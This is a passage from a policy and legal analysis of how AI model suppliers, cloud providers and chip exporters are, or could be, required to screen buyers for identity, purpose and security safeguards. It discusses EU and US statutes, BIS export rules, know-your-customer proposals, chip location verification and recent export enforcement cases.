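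Under Project Glasswing, by contrast, Anthropic chooses the customers before they get the model, and they must be organizations it trusts that have a defensive purpose. *Redeploying Fable 5* sets no minimum standard for how well a partner protects its own accounts. An infrastructure operator probably has better security than a start-up, but size is a less reliable measure of security than an audit. A small hospital may be unable to get access even if it is careful about security.

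OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 in a similar way. At the government's request, it first gave the model to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. HSF Kramer describes the recipients as approved organizations that had access while officials looked into security concerns. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" toward a wider release. Approval again depended mostly on who the customer was, and sharing the list with officials gives the government some influence over sales for which no statute requires a license.

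These programs come closer to judging individual buyers than any American rule on hosted models does. Their weakness is that the supplier can change the conditions at any time, and a rejected customer may never learn what it needed to prove.

### What AI statutes require

A legislature could turn such conditions into law, but the best-known AI safety statutes do not require a supplier to refuse a customer it knows to be careless.

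The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations. These developers must test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. They must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. A developer would therefore owe the start-up technical documentation but would not have to ask for any in return.

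The Act deals with careless users by placing duties on them directly. A company that uses a "high-risk" system, for example to sort job applicants, will have to assign competent people to oversee it. If it does not, the company is at fault, and its supplier has no general duty to check beforehand. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models comes closest to setting a condition on buyers. It mentions limiting access to vetted users as one measure a developer might take, and leaves the vetting to the developer.

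California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. It also penalizes developers that break their own frameworks. A developer that promised in its framework to screen every business customer, then sold to the start-up without screening it, could face a penalty of up to $1 million. A competitor that had promised nothing about its customers could make the same sale without penalty, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep such promises out of the framework.

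New York's legislature went further in June 2025, passing a version of the RAISE Act that banned releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The test concerned the model, not the buyer. The legislature and the governor later agreed on amendments that brought the law close to California's.

### Lawsuits over what a provider knew

Courts may create a duty where the statutes do not. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that OpenAI's own systems flagged hundreds of his messages to ChatGPT for self-harm, but that the company let the conversations continue. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death and argues that he broke its terms of use. The case concerns a vulnerable individual rather than a business without safeguards.

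The argument about knowledge could still apply to business customers. A host sees how customers use its model after the sale, so it may learn that one of them is dangerous even if nothing on the sign-up form suggested it. It is hard to say whether an automated flag counts as knowledge if no employee read it. Anthropic deliberately sets Fable's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so one flag is weak evidence about a customer. Several hundred flags on one account are much better evidence, and a company that never looks at them starts to resemble the manager who removed the security question from the form. But if courts treat every flag as knowledge, providers will have a reason to monitor less.

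### The short life of control number 4E091

None of this helps once a customer has its own copy of a model. BIS tried to deal with copies in its *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), which added entry 4E091 to its list of controlled items. The entry covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that only the very largest training runs exceeded. One H100 chip sustaining 400 trillion operations per second would take about 7,900 years to do that much work, so a developer with 25,000 of them would need just under four months.

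Anyone sending such weights abroad needed a license, whatever the destination. BIS would normally refuse one if the recipient or its ultimate parent had its headquarters outside the United States and 18 listed partners, such as Germany, Japan and Canada. Under an exception, companies from the listed places could receive the weights without a license if they kept them outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, in a facility that met three of BIS's security guidelines for data centers.

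| Who wants a copy of the weights? | Where will it keep them? | Does the site meet the security guidelines? | Result under the 2025 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| German company | Brazil | Yes | No license needed |
| German company | Germany | No | License needed |
| Brazilian company | Brazil | Yes | License needed, and BIS would normally refuse |
| American company | Texas | No | No license needed, because nothing leaves the country |

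The exception is probably the clearest safeguards condition that BIS has written for AI. A German company could meet it by improving its building and computer security, without having to persuade an official. But security mattered only if the company passed the headquarters test. The Brazilian company could expect a refusal however secure its data center was. The rule did not cover the American company at all, even though it was careless about security.

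The exception applied only if the facility met the guidelines, regardless of what the exporter knew, so an exporter that honestly but wrongly believed a customer was secure could not use it. Knowledge did matter for a red flag that BIS added for cloud companies. A cloud company that helped train a controlled model for a customer from outside the listed places was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the weights. If so, the company had to apply for a license or tell the customer to get one. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* explains that BIS had in mind foreign companies' American subsidiaries, which could train a model in the United States and then send it to the parent company's country.

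The 2025 BIS rule was more lenient toward foreign staff than Lutnick's June 2026 letter. The rule exempted permanent employees of companies from the United States and the listed partners, so a French researcher at an American laboratory could have worked with controlled weights without a license. Under the letter, a French researcher at Anthropic could not even use Fable 5. The letter also restricted access to a model, whereas 4E091 covered only the weights.

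**Published weights.** BIS did not control models whose weights anyone could download, as Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes. BIS also let the best published model raise the threshold for closed ones. If a developer would need 3 × 10^26 operations to match the best published model on widely used benchmarks, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would not be controlled, even though it had passed the original threshold.

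This makes sense if the aim is to avoid controlling abilities that everyone already has. But a Chinese company could apparently have loosened American controls by publishing a good enough model. Benchmarks are also only a rough guide to danger. A closed model might be much better than a published one at breaking into computers, yet still have escaped the controls because the two matched at mathematics and general knowledge.

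No exporter ever had to comply with 4E091. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, says companies were due to start complying with most of the rule on May 15, 2025. Two days before that, BIS told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The rule was not formally rescinded until the November 2026 rule. Holland & Knight confirms that the rescission also removed the control on weights and a provision that had extended the control to models trained abroad on American chips.

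An American developer apparently no longer needs a license to send the weights of its best model to the German company with the insecure site. It would still have to stop if it knew of a forbidden end use or got a letter from BIS. Few such transfers may happen, because developers have a strong commercial reason to keep their best weights to themselves, but the law no longer makes them depend on how well the recipient would guard the weights.

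### Security levels as a condition for receiving weights

A legislature that wanted to ask that question again would need a standard. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the research organization RAND, offers one. It defines five security levels by the kind of attacker the defenses should be able to stop.

| Security level | Attackers that the defenses should probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
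| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

RAND wrote the levels for developers protecting their own models, but a thief could also steal a copy from a customer. A law could forbid developers to give the weights of a listed model to any recipient they know, or have reason to know, is below level 3. That would give "lacks safeguards" a definite meaning, much as biosafety levels do for laboratories. RAND also describes measures for reaching each level, such as keeping few copies of the weights, limiting who can access them, and hiring outsiders to try to steal them. An auditor could check many of these measures.

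A recipient's security level can also be high enough for one model but too low for another. Criminals might want to steal a model that writes convincing scam emails, whereas a foreign intelligence service might assign its best people to stealing one that finds unknown flaws in banking software. The law would therefore have to set a level for each class of model. Requiring level 5, the highest, could amount to a ban, because RAND judged in 2024 that this level was not yet achievable.

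RAND's security levels also cover only theft. A company could protect its copy of the weights well enough to keep a state agency from stealing it and still let anonymous customers use the model through a chatbot. The levels do not measure customer screening or monitoring, which the start-up needs at least as much as secure servers. They are even less useful for hosted access, because the customer never holds the weights and a thief would have to steal an access key instead.

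### Open release and the missing buyer

A security condition can't apply when a developer posts weights for anyone to download. The developer may be almost certain that some downloaders are malicious, but it usually doesn't know who they are, so a law that requires knowledge about a particular recipient would almost never apply.

Because 4E091 excluded published weights, a developer that could not get a license to send weights to one university in Brazil could have published them without a license for everybody, including that university and foreign intelligence services. BIS could answer that no license can keep public information from a foreign government, and that companies rarely give away their most valuable product just to avoid paperwork. Still, the exclusion placed the fewest duties on the most permanent kind of release.

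A developer that requires people to apply before they download model weights has identified recipients, and it learns their names, employers and intended uses. If an applicant admits to having no security, the developer has actual knowledge of that. If the law punishes only knowing supply, requiring applications therefore creates a legal risk that the developer would avoid by posting the weights openly. To cover open release, a legislature would have to regulate the decision to publish, based on what the model can do, because there is no buyer to assess at that point.

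## Can a supplier find out whether a buyer is safe?

A supplier that has a particular buyer to assess can try to find out who the buyer is, who owns it, what it will do with the product, and whether its safeguards work. Each question is harder to answer than the one before. Most AI rules and proposals concentrate on identity and ownership, and the careless start-up from the opening case would pass both checks because it is a real company and its owners are who they say they are.

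| What the supplier wants to know | Main evidence | What the evidence cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the buyer? | Company documents, payment details, internet addresses | Whether the person using the account is the one who opened it |
| Who owns it? | Ownership registers and the company's own declarations | Owners who hide behind somebody else |
| What will it do with the product? | Its stated purpose and its pattern of use | The content of the work, unless the supplier can read it |
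| Do its safeguards work? | Questionnaires, audits and tests | Whether they will still work next month, or against a better attacker |

### Who the buyer is and who owns it

In 2023 an American cloud company had no duty to verify a customer's identity before renting it advanced AI chips. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed requiring such checks, as banks already do. A compute provider would collect a customer's proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and list of directors. For each "beneficial owner", meaning anyone who exercises substantial control over the company or holds at least 25 percent of it, the provider would also collect a birth date, nationality, home address and identity number. It would then check this information against government registers.

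The provider would report some customers to the government. Egan and Heim suggest warning signs such as money from an unclear source, a board with significant ties to a country of concern, or an order for far more computing power than developers normally use for the best current models.

They expect companies to have most of this information ready, because their banks already ask for it. That is probably true of honest customers, but the US Treasury's financial crime unit has had trouble enforcing its rules against dishonest ones who hide behind shell companies, which exist mainly on paper. A certificate of incorporation proves that such a company exists, and a register may name its owner, but neither shows whether that owner is acting for somebody else.

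Online details are even weaker evidence. Heim and colleagues note that customers can fake much of what a cloud company collects about them, including names, billing addresses and internet addresses. They think a provider may have to commission an intelligence report on a company and its owners to catch a well-funded impostor, as banks do for their riskiest clients. A provider could afford that for a few dozen customers, but not for everyone who signs up with a credit card.

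Egan and Heim therefore wanted to check only the largest customers. They suggested starting at about the amount of computation OpenAI used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million. Only a handful of models had passed that level in 2023, and any customer who could pay for such a training run could also handle the paperwork.

The US Commerce Department proposed a much broader rule in January 2024. The *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) would have covered every American company that rents out computing infrastructure, whatever the size of the order, and even for free trial accounts. Each provider would have had to identify its foreign customers and their owners before opening an account, collect their addresses, payment details, phone numbers and IP addresses, and keep the records for at least two years after the account closed. According to Baker Botts,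 providers would also have had to certify their programs to BIS every year and would have been responsible for their foreign resellers' compliance.

The standard was a "reasonable belief" that the provider knew the customer's true identity. For cases where it could not form that belief, a provider needed written procedures setting out when it would refuse an account, when it would let the customer start with restricted or closely monitored access, and when it would close an account after the checks had failed. This is more flexible than pass or fail, and it would have spared many honest customers with unusual paperwork from being refused.

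The 2024 proposal used the same 25 percent ownership test as Egan and Heim. If five Chinese investors each held 20 percent of a company, it could have named no beneficial owners, provided none of the five also exercised substantial control. The data center rule of November 2026 is stricter, since a data center's checks are supposed to find any ownership link to a restricted country, however small. The same company could therefore still cause trouble for a chip seller today.

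Once a provider had verified that a customer and all its owners were American, nothing else in the proposal applied to the account, so the careless start-up would only have had to prove that it was American. The proposal also didn't require providers to collect any information about security from foreign customers. It was meant to keep foreign hackers off American computers and to help the police trace them, so it screened customers mainly by identity and secondarily by purpose.

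The Commerce Department does not seem to have finished the rule. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and proposals, lists it as proposed but not enacted. The department relied on two executive orders, and President Trump revoked one of them, Order 14110 on AI, in January 2025. A presidential notice of March 2026 in the Federal Register (2026) mentions that revocation but no revocation of the other order, 13984, so the department may still have the power to require identity checks. It may not want to use that power, since the proposal is missing from the highlights of BIS's spring 2025 plans in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025), though a list of highlights is weak evidence.

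Chip sellers now do some of this work instead, because under the November 2026 rule a foreign data center's silence about its customers can count as knowledge on the seller's part. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that suppliers and operators may need to learn about their customers' customers, but that existing contracts may not entitle them to this information. The Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) points out that a middleman can also hide who ultimately gets the computing power.

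Each extra company between a supplier and the final user makes the supplier's information about that user less reliable. A server maker might sell to a data center in Johor, which rents to a reseller in Singapore, which serves an app developer with a client in Shenzhen. The server maker learns the truth about the client only if the developer, the reseller and the data center each pass it on. If each does so nine times in ten, independently of the others, the server maker gets a true answer about 73 percent of the time.

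### What the buyer is doing

A supplier can ask a buyer what it plans to do, but Egan and Heim admit that the answer is hard to verify. How much the supplier can see depends on what it supplies. A company that hosts a model receives every request, so Anthropic can screen what people send to Fable. A company that rents out chips normally can't inspect its customers' code or data, and a developer that has handed over model weights can't see how the buyer uses them.

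Heim and colleagues concluded that a company that rents out chips could probably estimate how much computation a customer had used and tell roughly what kind of work it was, without reading anything confidential.

The amount follows from the bill. If a customer rents 1,000 H100 chips for 30 days, and each could run at its top speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second the whole time, the total would be:

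1,000 × (1.979 × 10^15) × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 5.1 × 10^24 operations

Real workloads get much less out of a chip, so this figure is an upper limit. It is about a twentieth of 10^26 operations, the threshold for BIS's short-lived control on model weights. The provider therefore knows, without inspecting any code, that the customer did not train a model of that size on those chips in that month. The customer can hardly falsify the figures, because it is paying for the hours.

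But the customer may also have rented chips from other companies. An AI developer could split a training run between providers, training for a month with one and then moving the half-finished model to the next. Some bank customers have avoided reporting rules in a similar way. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers began to split large sums across days and accounts. This practice is known as structuring, and Congress eventually made it a crime.

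A developer that moves between providers may stay under the threshold for total computation at each one, but it still uses an unusually large number of chips at once. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest that providers record how fast a customer computes as well as the total. Providers could also compare their records, though Egan and Heim warn that antitrust law may limit what competitors can tell each other. They want the government to publish guidance on this.

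**The kind of work.** In 2024 a very large training run had a recognizable pattern. It kept tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, the chips exchanged data with each other in regular ways, and little traffic went to or from the internet. A public chatbot presumably looks different, since its chips get busier when people are awake and it sends out answers all day.

Software can learn such patterns. One group of researchers trained a classifier on data from more than 3,000 jobs run on AI chips, and it told ten types of model apart with 95 percent accuracy. Other researchers got similar results on different kinds of high-performance computing, some using only the amount of electricity the machines drew.

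Heim and colleagues are rightly cautious about these results. The researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a small range of hardware, so the data were tidier than a commercial provider's would be. Nobody in the experiments had a reason to cheat. A real customer could disguise a training run by changing how it uses the chips, although this would probably slow the work down. The delay may deter a company in a hurry to release a product, but it would matter less to a government that wants a weapon.

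Even a perfect classifier would show the provider only that a customer is training a large model, not whether the model is for designing vaccines or toxins. Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that a provider could not check what data a customer had trained on, or whether the customer had run a particular safety test, without seeing the code or data. Forbidden purposes usually differ from permitted ones in these details.

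"Confidential computing" may eventually offer a way around this. It runs a customer's job in a sealed part of the hardware that even the machine's owner cannot look into. Some cloud companies already sell it as a privacy feature. The hardware can also produce a proof of selected facts about the job, so a customer might prove that it ran a required safety test without showing anybody the model. Heim and colleagues thought this needed further development before providers could use it widely.

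### Where the chips are

A dishonest buyer can give accurate documents for a data center in Malaysia, take delivery there, and then ship the servers to China. Location verification is meant to detect this. It is the subject of the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to put it into the annual defense bill. Congress had not yet passed the defense bill then, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

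The committee's version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The term covers much more than tracking devices. It includes "periodic on-site audits or inventories", according to the text quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) also lists company attestations and location signals (pings). The committee's bill does not force companies to use location tracking or remote shutdown, and it lets some existing security practices count. The Commerce Department could therefore choose anything from a signed statement to an automatic signal, and the law's value would depend heavily on that choice.

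A ping can be hard to fake if a trusted computer times it. The computer sends the chip a message, the chip answers using its own secret key, and the computer measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometers per second. If a chip answers a computer in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, the signal took at most 1 millisecond each way, so the chip is at most 300 kilometers away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, and an answer from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. A smuggler can make a chip look farther away by adding delay, but cannot make it look closer. The method fails if someone extracts the secret key and answers from another machine.

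In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said in November that Nvidia's staff had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America.

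Nvidia itself then weakened the industry's case. Eastland reports that Nvidia will require "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, to adopt software called Fleet Intelligence, which can track processors' locations for US government audits. Tracking therefore seems feasible for customers who cooperate. It is less reliable against smugglers, because the customer has to keep the software running and a smuggler can unplug the server.

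A chip that doesn't respond may be broken, switched off for repairs or on its way to China. The committee's version would require a report to BIS if a mechanism still fails, after a reasonable time for repairs, to confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden countries. It would also require reports of evidence of tampering.

Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so an owner could clear away anything incriminating before the inspector arrives. With smuggled chips, the owner would more likely need to hide that servers are missing. An owner that had sold its servers might borrow others for the day. An inspector would need to check serial numbers, not just count servers, to catch this.

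Even a perfect location check can't show who is using a chip, what the chip is computing, or how easily a thief could get into the server. If the Johor data center rents 800 H100s to Chinese companies, the check will correctly place every chip in Johor. The chips that Tencent has agreed to lease in Southeast Asia would also pass. Location verification can enforce a rule about where chips may go, but enforcing a rule about missing safeguards requires other evidence.

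### Whether the safeguards work

The buyer's own safeguards play only a small part in Egan and Heim's scheme. They suggest that if the US government made AI companies' voluntary safety promises compulsory, a compute provider could ask customers to confirm that they follow safe development practices and security standards before giving them access. Asking is useful when the answer is no, as it was with the start-up, but a buyer can easily answer yes without having the safeguards.

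A compute provider already knows something about a customer's security because it supplies part of it. The provider guards the building, keeps the hardware up to date and runs the firewalls. The customer decides who may log in, trains its own staff and protects the data it produces. The provider can therefore vouch for its own measures, but not that the customer's engineers will keep access keys off public web pages. Heim and colleagues think that a careful customer of a careful provider is probably safe from most opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not from a state-backed hacking group.

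An outside audit gives better evidence than a form. The auditor can check whether former employees still have working passwords, and can pay someone to try to break in. But an audit can go out of date, and it covers only what the auditor agreed to examine, so a favorable report on the start-up's servers might leave out its anonymous customers.

The cloud company could check in ten minutes whether the start-up screens its customers, by having an employee try to open an account on the start-up's website under an invented name. If the account works, the cloud company knows that the start-up does not screen them, and a court would find it hard not to treat this as actual knowledge. If the start-up refuses the account, the cloud company learns only that one clumsy attempt failed.

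It is generally easier to prove that safeguards have a gap than that they are adequate, because a single failure reveals a gap, while a long run of passes does not prove that the safeguards will hold against the next attacker. This favors a ban that applies only when the supplier knows of a gap, since the supplier never has to prove that a buyer is safe. Under a law that required suppliers to confirm adequate safeguards before every sale, they would have to prove something much harder. The drawback of the ban is still that the cloud company may prefer not to run the experiment.

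A host can also find evidence about safeguards after the sale. If someone steals the start-up's access key, the host may suddenly see requests at three in the morning from a country where the start-up has no customers, but the thief will have received some answers by the time the host notices.

### Why most refused buyers would be harmless

Even a fairly accurate check makes many mistakes when unfit buyers are rare. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 applicants, 100 are unfit, and the check catches 90 percent of those but wrongly refuses 5 percent of everybody else. It refuses 90 unfit applicants, misses 10, and refuses 495 fit ones. Only about 15 percent of its 585 refusals are right.

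The check is still useful, because it reduces the share of unfit buyers among those admitted from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent. But it also turns away more than five harmless applicants for each unfit one, and that ratio depends mostly on how common unfit buyers are among applicants.

| Unfit applicants in 10,000 | Total refusals | Refusals that are right | Share that are right | Unfit applicants who pass |
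|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,350 | 900 | 67% | 100 |
| 100 | 585 | 90 | 15% | 10 |
| 10 | About 509 | 9 | 2% | 1 |

The same arithmetic explains why Heim and colleagues worry that a 5 percent error rate may be too high for a system that reports customers' workloads to the government. If very few jobs break a rule, nearly all the reports will be false alarms, and officials will probably stop reading them.

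A supplier can make fewer mistakes by checking refused applicants a second time. If it runs an independent check of the same accuracy on the 585 it refused, it will again refuse 81 of the 90 unfit ones and about 25 of the 495 harmless ones. About three-quarters of its 106 refusals are then right, but it has let through 9 more unfit applicants, making 19 in all. That trade-off is clearly worthwhile for a writing assistant. For a model that could help someone to make a weapon, the supplier might reasonably prefer to refuse all 585.

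These figures also affect whether the supplier legally "knows" that a buyer is unfit. After the first check, a flagged applicant has a 15 percent chance of being unfit. That is hardly the "high probability" in BIS's definition of knowledge, so the result works better as a red flag that the supplier must look into. After the second check, the chance is about 77 percent, and a supplier that sold anyway would be in a much weaker legal position. A ban on knowing supply, applied sensibly, would then stop 106 sales rather than 585.

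In the calculation, the 10 who slip through the first check do so by luck. In practice, they may well be the ones who prepared most carefully, and so the most dangerous. Someone who has bought good forged documents will probably pass a second check that relies on the same documents. The wrongly refused applicants won't be random either. If ties to a country of concern count as a warning sign, most wrongful refusals will be of companies whose founders were born there.

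Banks spend heavily on such checks. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that complying with financial crime rules cost American financial institutions $40.7 billion in 2022. They expect a scheme for compute to be far cheaper because it would cover so few customers. Banks also needed pressure before they did the work. From 1972 to 1985, regulators did not enforce the duty to report large cash transactions, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports and more evasive behavior by customers.

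### Privacy, trade secrets and the need to look

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American civil liberties group, supported the 2024 proposal's aim of preventing misuse but objected that the government wanted too much data. To find out which customers were foreign, providers would have had to ask Americans for documents too. CDT's *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* warned that storing so many personal details for so long was poor practice and might break European data protection law. Providers would also have had to tell the government about foreign customers who trained certain large models. CDT said the Stored Communications Act, an American privacy law, prohibits providers from disclosing some of this information without a subpoena or similar legal process.

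The legal conflict is a good reason to redraft the reporting duty, for example by requiring officials to get a subpoena first. The complaint about quantity is stronger. It is hard to see why a student in Lyon who tries out a free server for an afternoon should have to leave her address, phone number and payment details on file for two years. The same requirements seem mild for a company about to rent enough chips to train a leading model, which makes Egan and Heim's threshold much easier to defend.

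However, the size of an order is only a rough guide to its danger. Egan and Heim concede that some smaller, specialized models already raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons, and their threshold would miss anyone training one. It would also miss the careless start-up, which doesn't train models and only sends questions to someone else's.

Trade secrets matter more when the supplier wants to know what the customer is doing. An AI developer's code and training data may be its most valuable property, and the company it rents chips from may be a competitor. Google and Microsoft, for example, both rent out computing power and build their own models. Egan and Heim expect that intrusive checks would provoke the industry and weaken American providers. They cite the 2016 dispute between the FBI and Apple as a sign of how strongly people feel about such access.

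Suppliers can reduce the intrusion by looking only when they have a reason. Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks for less risky work, perhaps after a suspicious event, and continuous monitoring only for riskier work. Providers already collect much of the information this would require, such as chip hours and power use, to bill customers and keep the machines running. This information is less private than a customer's code, but Heim and colleagues note that some technical measurements could reveal details of the customer's data.

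Confidential computing raises a harder problem for a law based on knowledge. A provider that sells it has arranged never to see what its customers do, and BIS tells exporters not to blind themselves. But a hospital may have a good reason to buy the service, such as keeping its patients' scans from the cloud company. Cloud companies do not normally read their customers' data anyway, so selling the service to the hospital is probably safe. Recommending it to a customer who had just started to explain what the model was for would look more like deliberately avoiding knowledge.

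## Are violations detected and punished?

US authorities punish export violations far more heavily than they did two years ago, but they often act years after the goods were exported. The largest recent penalties involve chip design software and chipmaking equipment. Prosecutors have also charged several people with smuggling AI chips to China, and most of those cases are still open.

### Civil and criminal penalties

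BIS can impose a civil penalty itself, after giving the company notice and the chance of a hearing. A criminal penalty requires the Justice Department to secure a conviction or a guilty plea. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes both in the U.S. Code's *§ 4819. Penalties*.

| | Civil | Criminal |
|---|---|---|
| State of mind | The penalty clause names none | The person acted "willfully" |
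| Maximum fine for each violation | $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater | $1 million |
| Prison | None | Up to 20 years |
| Other consequences | Loss of licenses, ban on exporting controlled items | Forfeiture of the goods and the proceeds, export ban of up to 10 years |

The civil penalty figure, from BIS's *Penalties*, is the statute's $300,000 adjusted for inflation up to January 2025. It did not rise in 2026 because officials lacked the price data for the next adjustment after a government shutdown, according to OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* (2026).

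National Law Review's *BIS Investigations* describes civil enforcement as strict liability, so an honest mistake can still lead to a fine. But some rules apply only to a supplier that knows certain facts about the buyer. One is the license requirement for chips going to a data center above the computing threshold. To enforce it, BIS has to show knowledge even in a civil case, though its published presumptions make that easier.

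In a criminal case, "willfully" generally means that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, though not necessarily which regulation it broke. The prosecutor must therefore prove beyond reasonable doubt both what the defendant knew about the buyer and that the defendant knew the sale was illegal. If a law banned sales to buyers without safeguards, an account manager who read the careless start-up's form but had never heard of the ban would know enough for a civil fine, but would not have acted willfully.

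Forged paperwork is valuable to prosecutors for this reason. People rarely forge documents for a sale they believe is legal.

The Act also requires a company to correct anything it has told the Commerce Department about a license once it receives information that would show a "reasonably prudent person" that an important fact has changed. A chip exporter that described a data center's customer checks in its license application could therefore break the law by not telling the department after learning that the data center had dropped those checks.

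### Sanctions that don't need a conviction

Anyone supplying specified items to a foreign party on the Entity List needs a license. Under section 744.11 of the EAR, officials can add a party if specific facts give them reasonable cause to believe that it has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. They don't have to show that it broke a law.

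Adding a buyer to the Entity List punishes it by cutting it off from all its American suppliers at once. BIS added 142 parties in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*, and it granted only 16 new licenses for listed companies in the last three quarters of 2025. Listing also spares BIS an argument about what a supplier knew of the buyer's plans, because the restriction applies to the buyer by name, even when officials listed it because of its purposes. A listed buyer may still find suppliers by using another name, and the Entity List would not cover a careless American start-up.

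BIS can issue a temporary denial order against a seller without hearing from the seller first. The order lasts up to 180 days and usually bars the seller from every transaction under the EAR. Other companies may not take part in such exports with the seller either. BIS needs grounds to think a violation is under way or imminent, but it doesn't need to prove willfulness to a jury. It can renew the order, and each renewal can last up to a year if the apparent violations keep recurring.

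### The Cadence and Applied Materials cases

In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip design software, agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy. The Justice Department's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay Over $140 Million* explains that the company had supplied China's National University of Defense Technology. The university had been on the Entity List since 2015 for building supercomputers that officials believed were used to simulate nuclear explosions.

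DLA Piper (2025) reports that Cadence's Chinese subsidiary dealt with the university under an alias, Central South CAD Center. According to BIS, Cadence admitted that employees of the subsidiary "knowingly transferred" the technology. The illegal exports were worth more than $40 million, and Export Compliance Daily's *Cadence Pleads Guilty, Fined for Illegal Chip Design Tech Exports to China* (2025) reports 61 violations. Cadence must also complete two audits of its compliance program.

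The BIS part of the settlement rested both on what Cadence actually knew and on what it had "reason to know", including its awareness of a high probability. NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025) calls this an escalation. This could matter a great deal for large companies, where the head office may have many warning signs about a customer even if only the local sales staff know the truth.

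A company that misreads the law can still face a civil penalty. Applied Materials, for example, sent ion implanters, machines used to make chips, to South Korea for further assembly and testing, and then to SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker on the Entity List. It apparently relied on an idea from customs law that enough work in South Korea would make the machines Korean. BIS rejected that reasoning, and in February 2026 the company agreed to pay about $252 million, the statutory maximum of twice the value of the transactions. Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026) contrasts this with Exyte, a German engineering company that reported its own violations at a Chinese chip plant. Exyte paid $1.5 million when the maximum was more than $5 million.

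### The chip-smuggling prosecutions

In November 2025 prosecutors charged two Americans and two Chinese nationals with sending hundreds of Nvidia chips to China. They allegedly used false shipping documents and a front company called Janford Realtor (Maruccia, 2025, *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*).

On December 8, 2025, the Justice Department announced another case, Operation Gatekeeper, against a US-based smuggling operation. The same day, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China, as The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026) recounts. The timing probably made it harder for prosecutors to persuade sellers that such exports were a serious matter.

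In the largest case, made public in March 2026, prosecutors charged a senior vice president of the server maker Super Micro, a sales manager and a contractor with conspiring to divert servers to China. According to the indictment, as reported in AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026), a company in Southeast Asia ordered $2.5 billion of servers, and at least $510 million worth went on to China. The defendants allegedly set out dummy servers for inspectors to count after the real ones had left. The sales manager is a fugitive, and the vice president has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro, which says the men broke its rules.

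In October 2026 prosecutors charged the owner of Earthmade Computer, a California company, with illegally shipping servers with Nvidia chips to China. The servers were worth more than $300 million. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* reports that he and others allegedly sent them through Malaysia and Singapore and gave American manufacturers false documents about the servers' destination. Most sales to Malaysia and Singapore needed no license at the time.

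A supplier that merely failed to ask questions is much harder to prosecute than these defendants, who knew what they were doing if the charges are true. *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026) describes a letter of November 17, 2026, in which 15 security and AI policy experts asked the Justice Department to examine whether Nvidia had kept selling to customers after seeing evidence of smuggling, or had "deliberately blinded itself to export control violations". The letter is a request for an investigation and not a charge, and Nvidia has said that strict compliance is a top priority. To convict a manufacturer in such a case, prosecutors would need evidence of what particular employees knew while they kept filling orders.

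### How many chips reach China anyway

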